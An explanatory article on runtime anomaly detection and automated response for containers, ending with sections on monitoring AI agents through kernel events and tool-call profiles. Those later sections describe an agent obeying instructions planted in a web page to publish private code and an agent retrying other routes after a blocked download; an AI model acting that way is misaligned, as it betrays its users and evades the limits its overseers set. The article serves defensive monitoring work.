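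It is hard to decide whether new behaviour is harmless enough to learn. El Khairi and colleagues give the example of a program that starts making `epoll_create` and `accept` calls because it has more visitors, and the same program making `execve` and `sendto` calls because an intruder has started a shell and is sending out data. CHIDS and STIDE-BoSC put all unfamiliar calls into one category, so they cannot tell the two cases apart. A person who approves a retraining therefore needs the original events as well as the scores.

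A model can also go out of date without a software release, for example when customers start using a neglected feature. Researchers call this concept drift, and some methods retrain the model only after detecting it. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports that models retrained this way were much more accurate than models that were never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than models retrained at regular intervals. The experiments used models that sort malware into families or classes, and malware changes for different reasons from a container's normal behaviour.

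*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a container release. After a software update, a parking service's processor use began to swing between idle and almost full load. The system recommended retraining only after three statistical tests agreed, which took about ten minutes but seems a sensible precaution against reacting to a brief spike. For an ordinary release, however, the monitor could read the version change from Kubernetes immediately, so statistical detection is more useful for unplanned drift.

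*METANOIA* (2025) updates its model continually as it monitors a host. The paper reports that it produced fewer false positives from drift than KAIROS, an older detector. KAIROS's precision dropped substantially when the researchers changed the days used as its reference data. Removing a single component of METANOIA added 81 false positives on average.

Researchers have also started to include drift in their test data. *CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for detecting cloud attacks from logs when normal behaviour shifts. Buyers can learn more from such tests than from a near-perfect score on recordings of a single software version.

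### Filtering alarms before anyone sees them

A detector can avoid some false alarms without changing its baseline. Tunde-Onadele and colleagues noticed that more than half of their false alarms came from samples that scored less than 10% above the threshold. Their system, SHIL, has a second model check these borderline samples and reports higher-scoring ones directly. The first model is an autoencoder trained on normal activity, and the second is a random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from examples of attacks. SHIL collects these examples itself after an earlier alert, by picking out the most unusual samples from the attack and discarding any that resemble normal activity.

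SHIL was tested on 46 vulnerabilities in 29 applications. For each vulnerability, four containers ran under different loads, and each container provided three minutes of training data.

| Method | Attacked containers detected | False positive rate per 0.1 s sample |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, threshold at the 95th percentile | 90.8% | 6.86% |
| Autoencoder, threshold at the 99th percentile | 81.1% | 1.27% |
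| SHIL, checking scores up to 120% of the threshold | 88.6% | 1.98% |
| SHIL, checking scores up to 200% of the threshold | 82.6% | 0.72% |

The second check gives a better trade-off than raising the threshold alone. With the wider range, SHIL detected slightly more attacks than the stricter autoencoder and raised 43% fewer false alarms. That is still far too many for a person to review. Each container produces 864,000 samples a day, so 48 containers with a false alarm rate of 0.72% would produce about 300,000 flagged samples a day. An operator could group many neighbouring samples into one alarm, but the test does not measure how many alarms would remain. Tunde-Onadele and colleagues acknowledge that SHIL does not update its models in real time and may raise false alarms when the workload changes quickly.

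Another filter raises an alarm only after several abnormal windows in a row. *Praxium* (2026) uses one in a system that finds the software installation responsible for a fault. The filter removes only brief false alarms, because a longer event such as a ten-minute backup fills 20 consecutive windows. If false alarms were instead independent and occurred in 1% of windows, requiring three in a row would reduce 1,382 a day to about one a week. The filter also delays a true alarm to the end of the third window and misses attacks that finish sooner.

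*Praxium* compares the time of an anomaly with a record of recent rollouts. It uses performance measurements, but the same comparison works with system calls. If `getrlimit` appears in every pod of a new cart version and in none of the old pods, the monitor can send the team that released it one request to confirm that the call is expected, instead of an alarm for each pod. I would not silence the whole monitor during a rollout, because the release may include a malicious library or an intruder may be active at the same time. The monitor should group only the alarms for the specific new behaviour, keep the events until someone has reviewed them, and leave rules for dangerous actions switched on.

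### Setting a threshold from an alarm budget

Many systems set the threshold at a percentile of the scores in the training data. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of normal windows will exceed the threshold, which gives the 1,382 false alarms a day in the earlier table. At the 99.99th percentile, there would be 14 a day. El Khairi and colleagues used the 99.99th percentile for CDL, which may partly explain why CDL missed most of the attacks in their tests.

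It is better to start from the time that people have. Suppose an analyst can spend two hours a day on alarms from the 48 pods, and each one takes 15 minutes. The budget is then eight false alarms a day, and the highest acceptable false positive rate is

*f* = 8 / 138,240 = 0.0058%.

The operator sets the threshold by scoring a week of normal activity that the model has not been trained on. The week should include pod startups, backups and at least one release. If the week contains 967,680 windows and the budget allows 56 alarms, the threshold goes just below the 56th highest score. Someone should look at those 56 windows before accepting the threshold. If 40 of them come from a nightly backup, adding the backup to the baseline allows a lower threshold for everything else.

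The operator then runs test attacks to measure how many the monitor detects at this threshold. With 98% detection and the same four attack windows as before, about a third of alarms would be true. If the monitor detects only 30%, lowering the threshold would exceed the alarm budget, so the operator has to find better data, improve the model or hire more analysts.

The operator can group all abnormal windows from one pod within, say, ten minutes and apply the alarm budget to groups, because the number of groups is closer to the number of investigations. Each service should also have its own threshold, or the noisiest service will use up all the analyst's time. Splitting the budget evenly between services is a reasonable start, with a larger share for those that hold sensitive data. After each release the operator should check the alarm count against the budget, because a threshold chosen for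 the previous version may not suit the new one.

### A higher threshold for killing

Alerts and automatic kills should have different thresholds because their mistakes have different consequences. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) describes an operator with a single kind of signal, for whom acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them.

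A simple cost comparison gives a minimum level of certainty for a kill. If killing a healthy pod costs *C*, and killing a compromised one prevents a loss of *L*, then killing is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is true exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is $5,000. Mistakenly killing one of six web replicas might cost $50 in failed requests and staff time, so killing it is justified only if at least 1% of alarms are true. Mistakenly killing the only copy of a database might cost $5,000, which raises the minimum to 50%. In the earlier example, a false positive rate of 1% means that only 0.3% of alarms are true, too few to justify killing either. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, 22% are true, which is enough to justify killing the web replica but not the database.

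Operators will usually want to limit mistaken kills too. A limit of one a month across the 48 pods means a false positive rate of about one in 4.1 million windows. When a test of *n* independent windows produces no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so confirming that the detector meets the limit would take about 12.4 million windows without a false alarm, or 90 days of data. Few teams run the same version for 90 days, and the test would have to be even longer because neighbouring windows are not independent.

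For most services, a statistical score alone is too weak to justify an automatic kill. Crossing the lower threshold can trigger an alert, but a kill also requires separate evidence that rarely occurs in normal operation, such as the execution of a program that was not in the container image.

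## Terminating a container, and gentler responses

Deleting a pod is the most disruptive response to an alarm and one of the slowest. By the time Kubernetes has removed the pod, the program that set off the alarm has often finished what it was doing. Blocking an operation in the kernel stops it before it happens and usually leaves the rest of the service running.

| Response | Typical mechanism | Operation that set it off | Cost of a false alarm |
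|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Falco rule | Goes ahead | An analyst's time |
| Delay | The kernel holds the process's system calls | Goes ahead later, or never | A slower service |
| Refuse the operation | Seccomp, LSM hook or Tetragon override | Does not happen | An error in the application |
| Kill the process | Seccomp or a signal | Does not happen under seccomp, but often goes ahead with a signal | A failed request or a restart |
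| Pause or isolate the container | cgroup freezer, packet filter or network policy | Usually goes ahead | One pod out of service |
| Delete the pod | Falco Talon and Kubernetes | Usually goes ahead | A restart and lost evidence |

### Delaying a suspicious process

*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) tested a response milder than termination but stronger than an alert. Its system, pH (process homeostasis), compares the system calls of every process on a computer with a baseline learned for that process's program. It delays or aborts calls only in the process that deviates, so one compromised worker of a mail server doesn't hold up the others.

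Delaying system calls suits cases where the detector may be wrong, because the delay can grow with the evidence. Suppose the kernel holds each call for 0.01 seconds and doubles this for every mismatch among the process's recent calls. With windows of six calls, a single unfamiliar call causes six mismatches, which raises the delay to 0.64 seconds per call. Ten mismatches raise it to about 10 seconds and 20 to nearly three hours, which in practice stops an attack. After a false alarm, the process returns to full speed once the mismatches are no longer recent. A false alarm can still slow the process badly, since a request that needs 100 system calls would take over a minute at 0.64 seconds each.

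pH stopped three quite different attacks in Somayaji and Forrest's experiments. But it could learn stable baselines automatically only for fairly simple programs that ran regularly, and it could also learn to accept an intrusion as normal. Kubernetes adds a further difficulty, because a delayed service may fail its health checks. Kubernetes then restarts it, and the delay has turned into a kill. Operators who want to try delays today could use seccomp's user notification, where the caller already waits for a supervising process to reply.

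### Refusing one operation

The kernel refuses an operation by returning an error number to the program. Seccomp can do this for a whole type of system call, and an eBPF program at an LSM hook can do it for a single file. If the hook returns `EPERM` (operation not permitted), `openat` fails with that error and the program that called it continues running. Haesbaert explains in *Signaling from within* that Elastic's security product for containers restricts access in this way. Cloudflare used an LSM hook to restrict the creation of user namespaces without modifying the kernel.

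Tetragon's override skips a function and returns a substitute value in its place. According to Tetragon's *Enforcement*, this generally works only for system calls and the kernel's security check functions. For a rule about particular files, a security check function is safer, because the file name can still change after the system call begins.

If a rule refuses any attempt by the thumbnail service to start `/bin/sh`, an intruder who controls python3 receives an error and no shell, while visitors still get their thumbnails. The operator must still find out how the intruder got in, because python3 remains compromised. A mistaken refusal can also cause trouble, because some programs retry a failed operation thousands of times a second, and an AI agent may try another command if its harness doesn't explain the refusal.

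A more ambitious approach is to refuse everything that a policy does not list. In *BPFCONTAIN* (2021), Findlay, Barrera and Somayaji built a system, BPFContain, that does this for each container, using eBPF programs at 38 LSM hooks. Somayaji had earlier worked on delaying calls that look abnormal. The policy for a container with the Apache web server and the MySQL database is about 20 lines long, because BPFContain adds restrictions that suit nearly every container, such as preventing it from mounting file systems or loading eBPF programs.

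BPFContain can also wait until a program has finished starting before it enforces the list. The policy names an event, such as the first read of a user's input, that marks the container as "tainted". Until then, the container may do things that the policy does not list, such as loading shared libraries. Afterwards, BPFContain refuses anything unlisted, and the container can't become untainted again. This avoids many false alarms, because a program behaves differently at startup than it does later. However, a malicious library that runs during startup also benefits from the looser limits.

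Different processes in one container may need different limits. Slides about BpfJailer from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers, describe stacking up to four layers of policy. In one example, one policy applies to both people and AI agents on a development server, and a second policy also applies to the agents.

### Blocking a known flaw until the patch arrives

A refusal can be narrow enough to block one vulnerability. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and the network equipment maker Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source system for attaching such protections, which OpenAI calls shields, to running software. An exploit and an ordinary request may depend on the same Linux operation, so a shield is supposed to stop only the behaviour that exposes the flaw. The service can then keep running while the permanent patch is tested for days or weeks.

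The published test concerned Java4Shell, a vulnerability in Java. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote a shield that added an input check to Java's decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The team attached the shield to a running copy of the search engine Elasticsearch. It rejected the malicious input, and Elasticsearch kept running. Killing the service would also have stopped the attack, but the replacement would have had the same flaw.

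Operators can observe what a proposed shield would do before they enforce it. The target machine verifies a signature before loading the shield, and a security chip called a TPM supports a record of each shield's loading and removal. In the conference talk *shirudo*, Borkmann and Fastabend (2026), two of the tool's developers, explain that they left out a special configuration language because AI agents work better with code. They also seal the system's files and programs against an intruder with administrator privileges. Linuxiac lists sandboxes for containers, pods and AI agents among the intended uses.

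The only evidence so far is one test by the system's developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* reports that Shirudo is a pre-release and that production use requires a specially patched kernel. Fastabend has said that his team often comes across vulnerabilities for which the kernel has no suitable place to attach a shield. Shirudo can modify an application's code instead, as it did with Java, but each such shield works only for that application.

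Cruzado reports in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* that Tetragon and Falco's eBPF drivers cannot load their programs on a host where Shirudo is enforcing its controls. An operator who already monitors containers with either tool would have to give it up on that host to get Shirudo's protection, which is a bad choice unless Shirudo can supply the same records.

### Killing a process from inside the kernel

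Seccomp can kill a process that makes a forbidden call before the call takes place. A signal sent by an eBPF program is less dependable, because the call may finish before the process dies. A process can't catch or ignore `SIGKILL`, but the kernel acts on it only at certain safe points, usually just before it returns control to the program. The kernel waits because a process that died in the middle of a system call could leave kernel locks that nothing would release.

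Haesbaert tried this because LSM hooks were unavailable on some of the systems that Elastic's product supports. He attached an eBPF program that killed any process that tried to open a file with a certain name. When `touch` tried to create the file, the kernel killed `touch`, but an empty file remained because the kernel had created it before acting on the signal.

He then repeated the experiment with other operations and file systems. The process died every time, but its last operation often succeeded:

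| Operation | Btrfs | tmpfs | ext4 | XFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, rename, truncate or link a file | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Change a file's permissions | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Write to a file | Succeeded | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

The XFS tests ran on an ARM machine with Linux 6.1 and the others on an x86 machine with Linux 6.5. Ext4, tmpfs and XFS prevent the write because they check for a fatal signal before starting it, which Btrfs doesn't do. On both machines, the signal prevented a process from creating another process with `fork` but not from writing to a pipe, a channel to another program. These results depend on how each part of the kernel happens to work, so a policy that relies on them could fail after an update. An operator can test this harmlessly by having a policy kill a process that deletes a temporary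 file, then checking whether the file still exists.

Tetragon therefore recommends combining the signal with an override when the operation must not finish. The policy for sensitive files in Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement* does both, so the program doesn't get the file and is killed before it can try another. A signal alone can be enough if the danger lies in what the program does next. For example, if `SIGKILL` stops a program during a read, the program can't use the data.

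BPFContain kills a process when LSM hooks give it no way to refuse an operation. Many attacks on the kernel end by calling an internal function that changes a process's privileges. BPFContain runs a check when that function starts, and kills the process if its container should not gain the new privileges. Findlay and colleagues describe this as a way to protect against new kernel flaws without patching the kernel. It is a last resort, though, because by then the attacker may already be running code in the kernel.

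### The race with a decision outside the kernel

A kill is even less likely to stop the operation if a program outside the kernel makes the decision, because the workload keeps running while that program reads the event, compares it with the rules and sends the signal.

In *eBPF-PATROL*, Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues (2025) tried to make this decision fast enough for enforcement. Their system takes events from the kernel through ring buffers, compares them with written policies, and can then refuse the call, kill the process or isolate the container. Policies can depend on the call's arguments, user and container. Decisions took 23 microseconds on average, and 99% took at most 41.

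These figures don't include the time until the process died. Opening and closing a file took 1.8 microseconds in Lim and colleagues' measurements, so a program could do this about a dozen times in 23 microseconds. Ghimire and colleagues state that eBPF-PATROL blocked forbidden calls immediately, but also that it evaluates policies asynchronously to avoid delaying the kernel. If the kernel doesn't wait for a decision, the call that triggered the rule will usually have finished before the decision is made, and only later calls can be blocked.

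The system blocked every attack in the tests and raised one false alarm, about a diagnostic script. It reduced the throughput of Redis and the web server NGINX by at most 2.5%. The attacks used commands that the rules already described, and the paper attributes the absence of other false alarms to deliberate rule design. The tests show that a written rule can produce a decision with little loss of throughput. A test of whether the rule prevents the operation has to check the result, for example by looking for the file that a blocked program was about to write.

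A kill signal sent from outside the kernel can also reach the wrong process. eBPF-PATROL sends its signal to a process ID, which Linux may already have reassigned to another process. This should be rare, but on a busy host it is worth checking the process's start time as well before sending the signal.

### Pausing or isolating a container

If the operator isn't sure about an alarm, they can pause the container while they investigate. Linux can freeze every process in a cgroup, which stops the processes from running but keeps their memory intact for inspection. If the alarm was false, the operator can thaw the container. Connections may time out during the pause, and if Kubernetes has a health check for the container, it will restart the container after a few failed checks. With Kubernetes' default settings this takes about half a minute, so the operator has to prevent the restart before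 relying on a pause.

Isolating the container from the network lets its programs keep running but makes it harder to send data out. Datadog can drop packets on the host, either from one process or from a whole cgroup, and the operator chooses which addresses or ports to block. The filter examines each packet, so it can also block traffic on connections that are already open.

Kubernetes' own network policies are less direct. Their rules can only allow traffic, so a new policy can't withdraw access that another policy grants to the same pod. Whether a new policy interrupts existing connections depends on the cluster's networking software. Operators should prepare a policy for suspicious pods in advance and test it with a connection already open.

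Changing a label can separate a suspicious pod from the service without deleting it. The Deployment and the service both select their pods by label. If someone changes a label that both use, the Deployment starts a replacement and the service stops sending traffic to the old pod, which stays available for investigation. Adding a label such as `suspicious: true`, as in an example from Falco Talon, doesn't have this effect, but a network policy can select pods by that label.

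### From an event to a deleted pod

Falco Talon is a response engine, a program that receives Falco's alerts and carries out actions in Kubernetes. Its rules can select alerts by name, priority, tags or other fields. Its actions include adding a label, applying a network policy, running a script, collecting logs and terminating a pod. In one example, Falco Talon responds to an alert about an unexpected outbound connection by terminating the pod and applying a policy against further connections.

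In the thumbnail service, an intruder who controls python3 starts curl to send customers' photographs to an outside server at 10 MB per second. The operator has configured Talon to terminate the pod but has not changed the default grace period, which is the time a pod gets to shut down in an orderly way. Kyverno's *Mutate termination Grace Periods Seconds* gives this default as 30 seconds.

| Time after curl starts | What happens | Basis for the figure |
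|---|---|---|
| 0.2 microseconds | The eBPF program has handled the event | Falco's sample measurements |
| 1.2 seconds | Falco raises an alert | Mean for a container escape in Syairozi and Arizal's test |
| 1.3 seconds | Talon asks Kubernetes to delete the pod | Illustrative |
| 1.5 seconds | Kubernetes asks the container's main process to stop | Illustrative |
| 31.5 seconds | Kubernetes kills whatever is still running | Default grace period |
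| 32 seconds | The pod has gone | Illustrative |

Curl could send about 12 MB before the alert and 315 MB before the kill. The grace period accounts for nearly all of this.

Kubernetes first sends `SIGTERM`, a signal that asks a process to finish its work and exit, to only the main process of each container, here python3. Linux ignores `SIGTERM` for process number 1 in a container unless the program has set up a handler for it, and many simple services haven't. Such a service and the intruder's curl will keep running for the full 30 seconds. During this time, Kubernetes stops sending new visitors to the pod but doesn't interrupt outgoing connections.

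Another Falco Talon example uses a grace period of 5 seconds, which would cut the total in the timeline to about 65 MB. A slide from SharkFest (2024), a network analysis conference, sets it to zero. With a zero grace period, Kubernetes removes its record of the pod without waiting for confirmation from the host, so the pod may disappear from the operator's list while its processes are still exiting. A very short grace period also cuts off customers' requests and may leave a database needing recovery when it restarts.

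Blocking the call in the kernel improves the timeline much more. If an LSM hook refuses curl's `connect`, no photographs leave over that connection, and it no longer matters much whether the pod runs for another 30 seconds. Talon can then collect evidence and remove the pod in an orderly way.

### What happens after a kill

If the monitor kills only curl, the container keeps running python3, and the intruder can start another program. If it kills python3, the container stops and Kubernetes normally restarts it in the same pod. If Talon deletes the pod, the Deployment creates a new one from the same image. The new pod has the same vulnerability, so an attacker who got in through a web request can send the request again.

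A false alarm can turn these restarts into a loop. Suppose a new release of the thumbnail service runs a harmless program at startup that isn't in the profile, and the monitor kills the container each time. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds before the first restart, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, and then five minutes before each later one, so the service is down most of the time. Deleting the pod can be worse because the delays don't carry over to a new pod, so Talon and the Deployment could keep deleting and creating pods every few seconds.

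A kill also destroys evidence. The process's memory is lost, including any program that ran only from memory and the encryption keys that might have revealed what the intruder sent. When Kubernetes deletes the pod, the files the container changed are usually lost too. Logs and kernel events survive only if another system has already stored them.

Terminating a container doesn't invalidate passwords that the intruder copied from the pod. Kubernetes can reject an access token tied to a deleted pod, but a database password or cloud account key works until somebody changes it. After a confirmed intrusion, operators therefore have to replace every credential the container could read. Kubernetes also can't undo what the container did elsewhere, such as deleting rows from a shared database.

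### Safeguards for automatic kills

Before switching on automatic kills, operators should run the rule without enforcement and count what it would have killed. Falco Talon has a `dry_run` setting for this. Sophos' *Automated response*, which covers suspending and killing processes and containers, strongly recommends dry runs before production use. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* describes moving an agent from observation to alerts and then to enforcement without redeploying it. Tigera sells software that does this, but the order makes sense for any workload. The trial should run long enough to cover a software release and a backup.

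The response should save evidence before taking any action that would destroy it. Talon can run actions in sequence, and the SharkFest slide shows it recording ten seconds of network traffic before terminating the pod, with the recording stored outside the cluster. If data is leaving at 10 MB per second, another 100 MB would leave during the recording, so it's usually better to block outgoing traffic first, even though the recording will then show only attempted connections. Some container runtimes can also save a running container's memory to a file. The file may contain passwords and customers' data, so it needs as much protection as the service itself.

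Operators should check what a product's capture feature saves. Datadog's `coredump` action, for example, saves the sensor's own records of processes, mounted file systems and file paths, mostly for debugging. The term usually refers to a copy of a program's memory, so an investigator who expected the suspicious program's memory would discover the mistake only after that memory was gone.

Limits on repeated kills prevent the worst loops. Datadog's sensor has automatic "disarmers" that suppress further kills for a container or executable if it has had too many within a configured period. The suppression lasts until the period ends. Both disarmers are on by default, and a rule's author can turn them off. Datadog's description doesn't give the default limits, so operators should check their own configuration. Someone should be paged when a rule is disarmed, because the repeated alarms may come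 from an intruder whose processes the sensor has stopped killing.

Falco Talon can limit the damage to a service. Its example configuration refuses to terminate a pod unless at least 33% of the replicas are healthy. With six replicas, this keeps about two in service. It also exempts StatefulSets, the Kubernetes objects that usually run databases, and DaemonSets, which run one pod on each host and often include the monitor itself. If an attack reaches all six replicas at once, the minimum will keep compromised pods running, and a person has to decide whether to take the service down.

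The sensor can also measure how fast the response is. For each kill, Datadog records when the process started, when the rule matched, when the sensor sent the signal and when the process exited. If a harmless test program runs for 800 milliseconds before it is killed, the operator knows roughly how much a real intruder could do in that time. The test should also check whether the forbidden operation succeeded, because the recorded times don't show this.

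Finally, someone on duty must be able to stop the automation with one command and restore a pod that it removed by mistake. For a database with a single copy, the monitor can block the suspicious connection automatically and let that person decide whether to kill the container. Datadog lets an analyst kill a process or isolate it from the network from an alert. If the analyst needs 15 minutes to investigate, the block must last that long, so operators should test it for at least 15 minutes.

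## Whether an AI agent can have a baseline

Killing a container whenever it departs from its baseline makes sense only if harmless departures are rare. They can be rare for a database or a web service, once the baseline covers backups, releases and failures. An AI agent may depart from its baseline several times on an ordinary working day, because much of its work is starting shells, installing packages and contacting hosts for the first time.

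### Where the variation comes from

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a test that fails on certain dates. On one run, the agent searches the project with `grep`, changes one line and runs the test again. On another run, given the same request, it reads about the problem on a website, installs `faketime`, a tool that gives a program a false date, and uses it to reproduce the fault. Both repairs work, but on the second run the agent contacted two new hosts and started a program that wasn't in the image, an event that Falco rates as critical. That event is good evidence of an intrusion in most services, but it is routine for a coding agent.

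Language models usually choose each word at random from the likely ones, so an agent's tool calls can differ even when the request is the same. Requests also differ, and the result of each tool call affects the next, so an agent that finds a library missing on one machine can end up installing it, a step it wouldn't need on another machine. The agent can also change during a job by gaining a new skill or connection.

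Each action can also involve several programs. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, early data from that product show about seven processes in the kernel for every action an agent logs. The announcement gives no sample size or method, and the number must vary a lot, since reading a file may need no new process and a software build may need thousands. At that rate, a run with 30 logged actions would start roughly 210 processes. If one start in 4,000 involved a program missing from the baseline, about 5% of runs would include at least one such start.

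### Ten kills a day

If a company's coding agent completes 200 runs a day, that 5% means ten runs a day use a never-seen program, and a monitor that terminates runs for novelty alone would stop all ten. If a real intrusion introduces an unfamiliar program once a month, the monitor would stop about 300 runs by mistake for each one it stops correctly.

These mistakes are also harder to recover from than the loss of a web replica, whose requests other replicas can handle. Nothing takes over when an agent is killed partway through a repair. If the harness restarts the task, the agent will probably meet the same obstacle, choose the same program and be killed at the same point. Killing the agent halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than if the change had finished or never started.

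Operators could review each new program and add it to the list. Whether the alarms then stop depends on how many programs are still to come. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, gives a rough answer from the recording itself. If *n* runs contain *f* programs that appeared in exactly one run, the expected number of new programs in the next run is about

*f* / *n*.

With 50 such programs in 1,000 runs, the next run brings 0.05 new programs on average, or ten a day at 200 runs a day. If *f* has grown to 200 after 10,000 runs, the agent still brings four new programs a day. A customer service agent with only one such program in 1,000 runs would bring a new one every five days at the same number of runs a day. The estimate assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so it will be too low when the agent moves to a new project.

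A list that grows for months may also come to include compilers, network tools and remote-login clients, so an intruder will find most of what they need already on it.

### Sysdig's case against baselines

Magallon (2026), in *Agentic AI Tooling*, sets out Sysdig's position, published in May, that traditional baselines "do not work for AI agents". The same agent takes different actions each time it does the same task, and users' requests add unlimited variation. Nobody can work out a policy by reading the agent's code, because its decisions come from a model's weights and whatever text it has just received. The agent also does its job through the actions that a monitor most needs to detect, such as starting a shell or connecting to an outside host.

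That last point is the strongest, because it would hold even if agents were perfectly predictable. An agent that ran the same shell commands every day would have a short, stable profile, but the profile would still include running a shell.

Magallon exaggerates the regularity of ordinary software, claiming that a web server always makes the same system calls. Abed and colleagues found that even MySQL produced different patterns under an unchanged workload. Still, an AI agent might install a new tool because a customer phrased a question differently, which MySQL doesn't do. Sysdig has based its drift detection on profiles of normal behaviour, so Magallon is conceding a weakness in something the company sells, although the article also advertises a newer product.

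In place of a learned baseline, Magallon proposes rules for known bad behaviour, tight sandbox limits and an audit of tool calls.

The example rule raises a critical alert when a container with "ai-agent" in its image name reads cloud keys, SSH keys, a file ending in `.env`, or any path containing "credentials". Magallon calls it a starting point, and it would need changes to reduce false alarms. Many projects keep ordinary settings in `.env`, and an agent asked to correct `credentials_test.py` would trigger the alert by opening it.

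Falco's default rules do badly at telling malicious agent sessions from harmless ones. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions in separate containers and scored each one by the number of different Falco rules it triggered. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was about 0.57. Chance would give 0.5. This is evidence against using rules written for servers, but the study didn't test Magallon's rule or others written for agents. Some of the attacks worked almost entirely through the text the agent read and wrote, so a kernel rule had little to detect.

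The sandbox limits are the stronger part of the proposal. An operator restricts the container with seccomp, AppArmor, network policies and a read-only file system, and then treats those limits as the baseline. If a coding agent may write only under `/workspace` and connect only to its model provider, the code repository and an internal package server, it can run many different programs without deviating from the baseline. An attempt to reach any other host counts as a deviation without a learning period.

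Harmless agents also run into limits. If the kernel refuses a connection, the agent may try three other ways to download the file, so a burst of refusals is worth investigating but doesn't prove an attack. Limits also don't prevent an agent from misusing what they permit. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page could publish private code through the repository it legitimately uses. Detecting that requires knowing what the agent was supposed to be doing, so Magallon also wants a record of each tool call, its arguments and the prompt behind it.

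### ARMO's case for a baseline per Deployment

In *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, Hirschberg (2026), ARMO's chief technology officer, argued in April that baselines fail because products learn a separate profile for each pod, and many pods exit before the learning has finished.

ARMO instead attaches the profile to the Deployment and its ServiceAccount, the identity that its pods use in Kubernetes. A new pod then inherits weeks or months of history. The profile covers four kinds of behaviour:

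- the tools the agent calls, and which calls usually go together
- the files, databases and document collections it reads or changes, and how much of them
- the credentials and roles it uses, as opposed to those it merely has
- its normal range of processor, memory and network use

The amounts matter because an agent that usually reads 50 records an hour may use the same permission and system calls when it suddenly reads 5,000.

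When behaviour changes, Hirschberg checks the change against the deployment records, looks at whether other kinds of behaviour have stayed the same, and compares resource use with the normal range. In one example, a customer support agent responds 40% more slowly after a recorded model update, which is expected drift because its credentials and network destinations stay the same. In another, a data analysis agent uses a new cloud role two hours after a release. The timing fits, but the release only changed a prompt, which shouldn't require a new role, so someone should investigate.

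This is a sensible way to sort alarms, and most operators already have the deployment records. But Hirschberg supports it with scenarios and gives no measured error rates. The records also cover only the operator's changes, not those that result from a user's request. If a developer asks a coding agent to try out a different database, the agent will install software, contact new hosts and read new files, even though the operator has released nothing new.

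A Deployment's longer history solves the problem of pods that exit too soon, but not the problem of agents that keep running new programs. Ten thousand runs are much better than ten for learning what an agent does, but if *f* / *n* is still high after ten thousand, the profile hasn't settled.

### Two companies describing two kinds of agent

Sysdig and ARMO both sell products that follow from their arguments, and each has picked examples that suit its case. Magallon begins with a coding agent that runs shell commands and changes cloud settings while restructuring a service. Hirschberg's examples include a summarising agent whose profile would be short, because it only reads three collections of documents and calls one internal service.

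Both would investigate an unexplained use of a cloud credential and want a record of tool calls. Sysdig also still compares agents with their past behaviour, since its AI Defense product can block "behavior drift" or hold it for human review. Help Net Security doesn't explain how the product measures drift, but reports that policies begin in alert mode.

The underlying disagreement is about how far an agent's job limits its behaviour. A narrow service agent has a fixed set of tools, usually no shell, and users who mostly want the same few things, so Hirschberg's method could work for it. Magallon's objections are hard to answer for a general coding agent, because its main tool is the shell, which can start any program. Many agents fall between these two, such as a data analysis agent that writes its own Python code but can't install packages.

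### Profiles of narrow agents

The best evidence for learned profiles comes from tool calls, which are fewer and easier to interpret than system calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) built such profiles for two simulated agents, one that sent patients to the right hospital departments and one that handled purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

TraceAegis, a system that checks an agent's runs for abnormal behaviour, allows harmless changes in the order of tool calls. For example, an agent helping a patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry, and may fetch either one first. TraceAegis uses past runs to sort the tools into levels, then splits each run into short units, such as looking up the symptoms, finding the department and fetching its checklist. Both orders produce the same units, whereas STIDE would store them as different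 sequences. A language model then summarises when each unit normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a familiar one doesn't fit the circumstances, such as when foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. With either of the two best language models, TraceAegis detected between 93% and 97% of abnormal runs. The best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. The published precision, recall and accuracy fit a test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs in which TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% to 8% of the normal ones. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, it wrongly flagged about 36% of the clinic agent's normal runs, so operators would have to test the model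 they plan to use.

In a separate trial at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 tampered sequences of tool calls. The agent there looked for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. One attack swapped the last two, so the agent wrote its report before verifying the result. This is encouraging evidence from a working system, but that agent's job was also very regular.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar figures by recording where each argument of a tool call came from. For example, an email address the user typed is safer than one the agent found in a stranger's message. The system learns from past runs which combinations of actions and sources are legitimate, and checks sensitive values against an allowlist. If neither check is conclusive, a language model decides whether the action fits the user's request. On two public collections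 of tasks, Agent-Sentry allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of successful prompt injections, which are attacks that plant instructions in text the agent reads. Sequeira and colleagues restrict their claim to agents built for a specific purpose, not general assistants.

### What lies behind the figure of 29.3%

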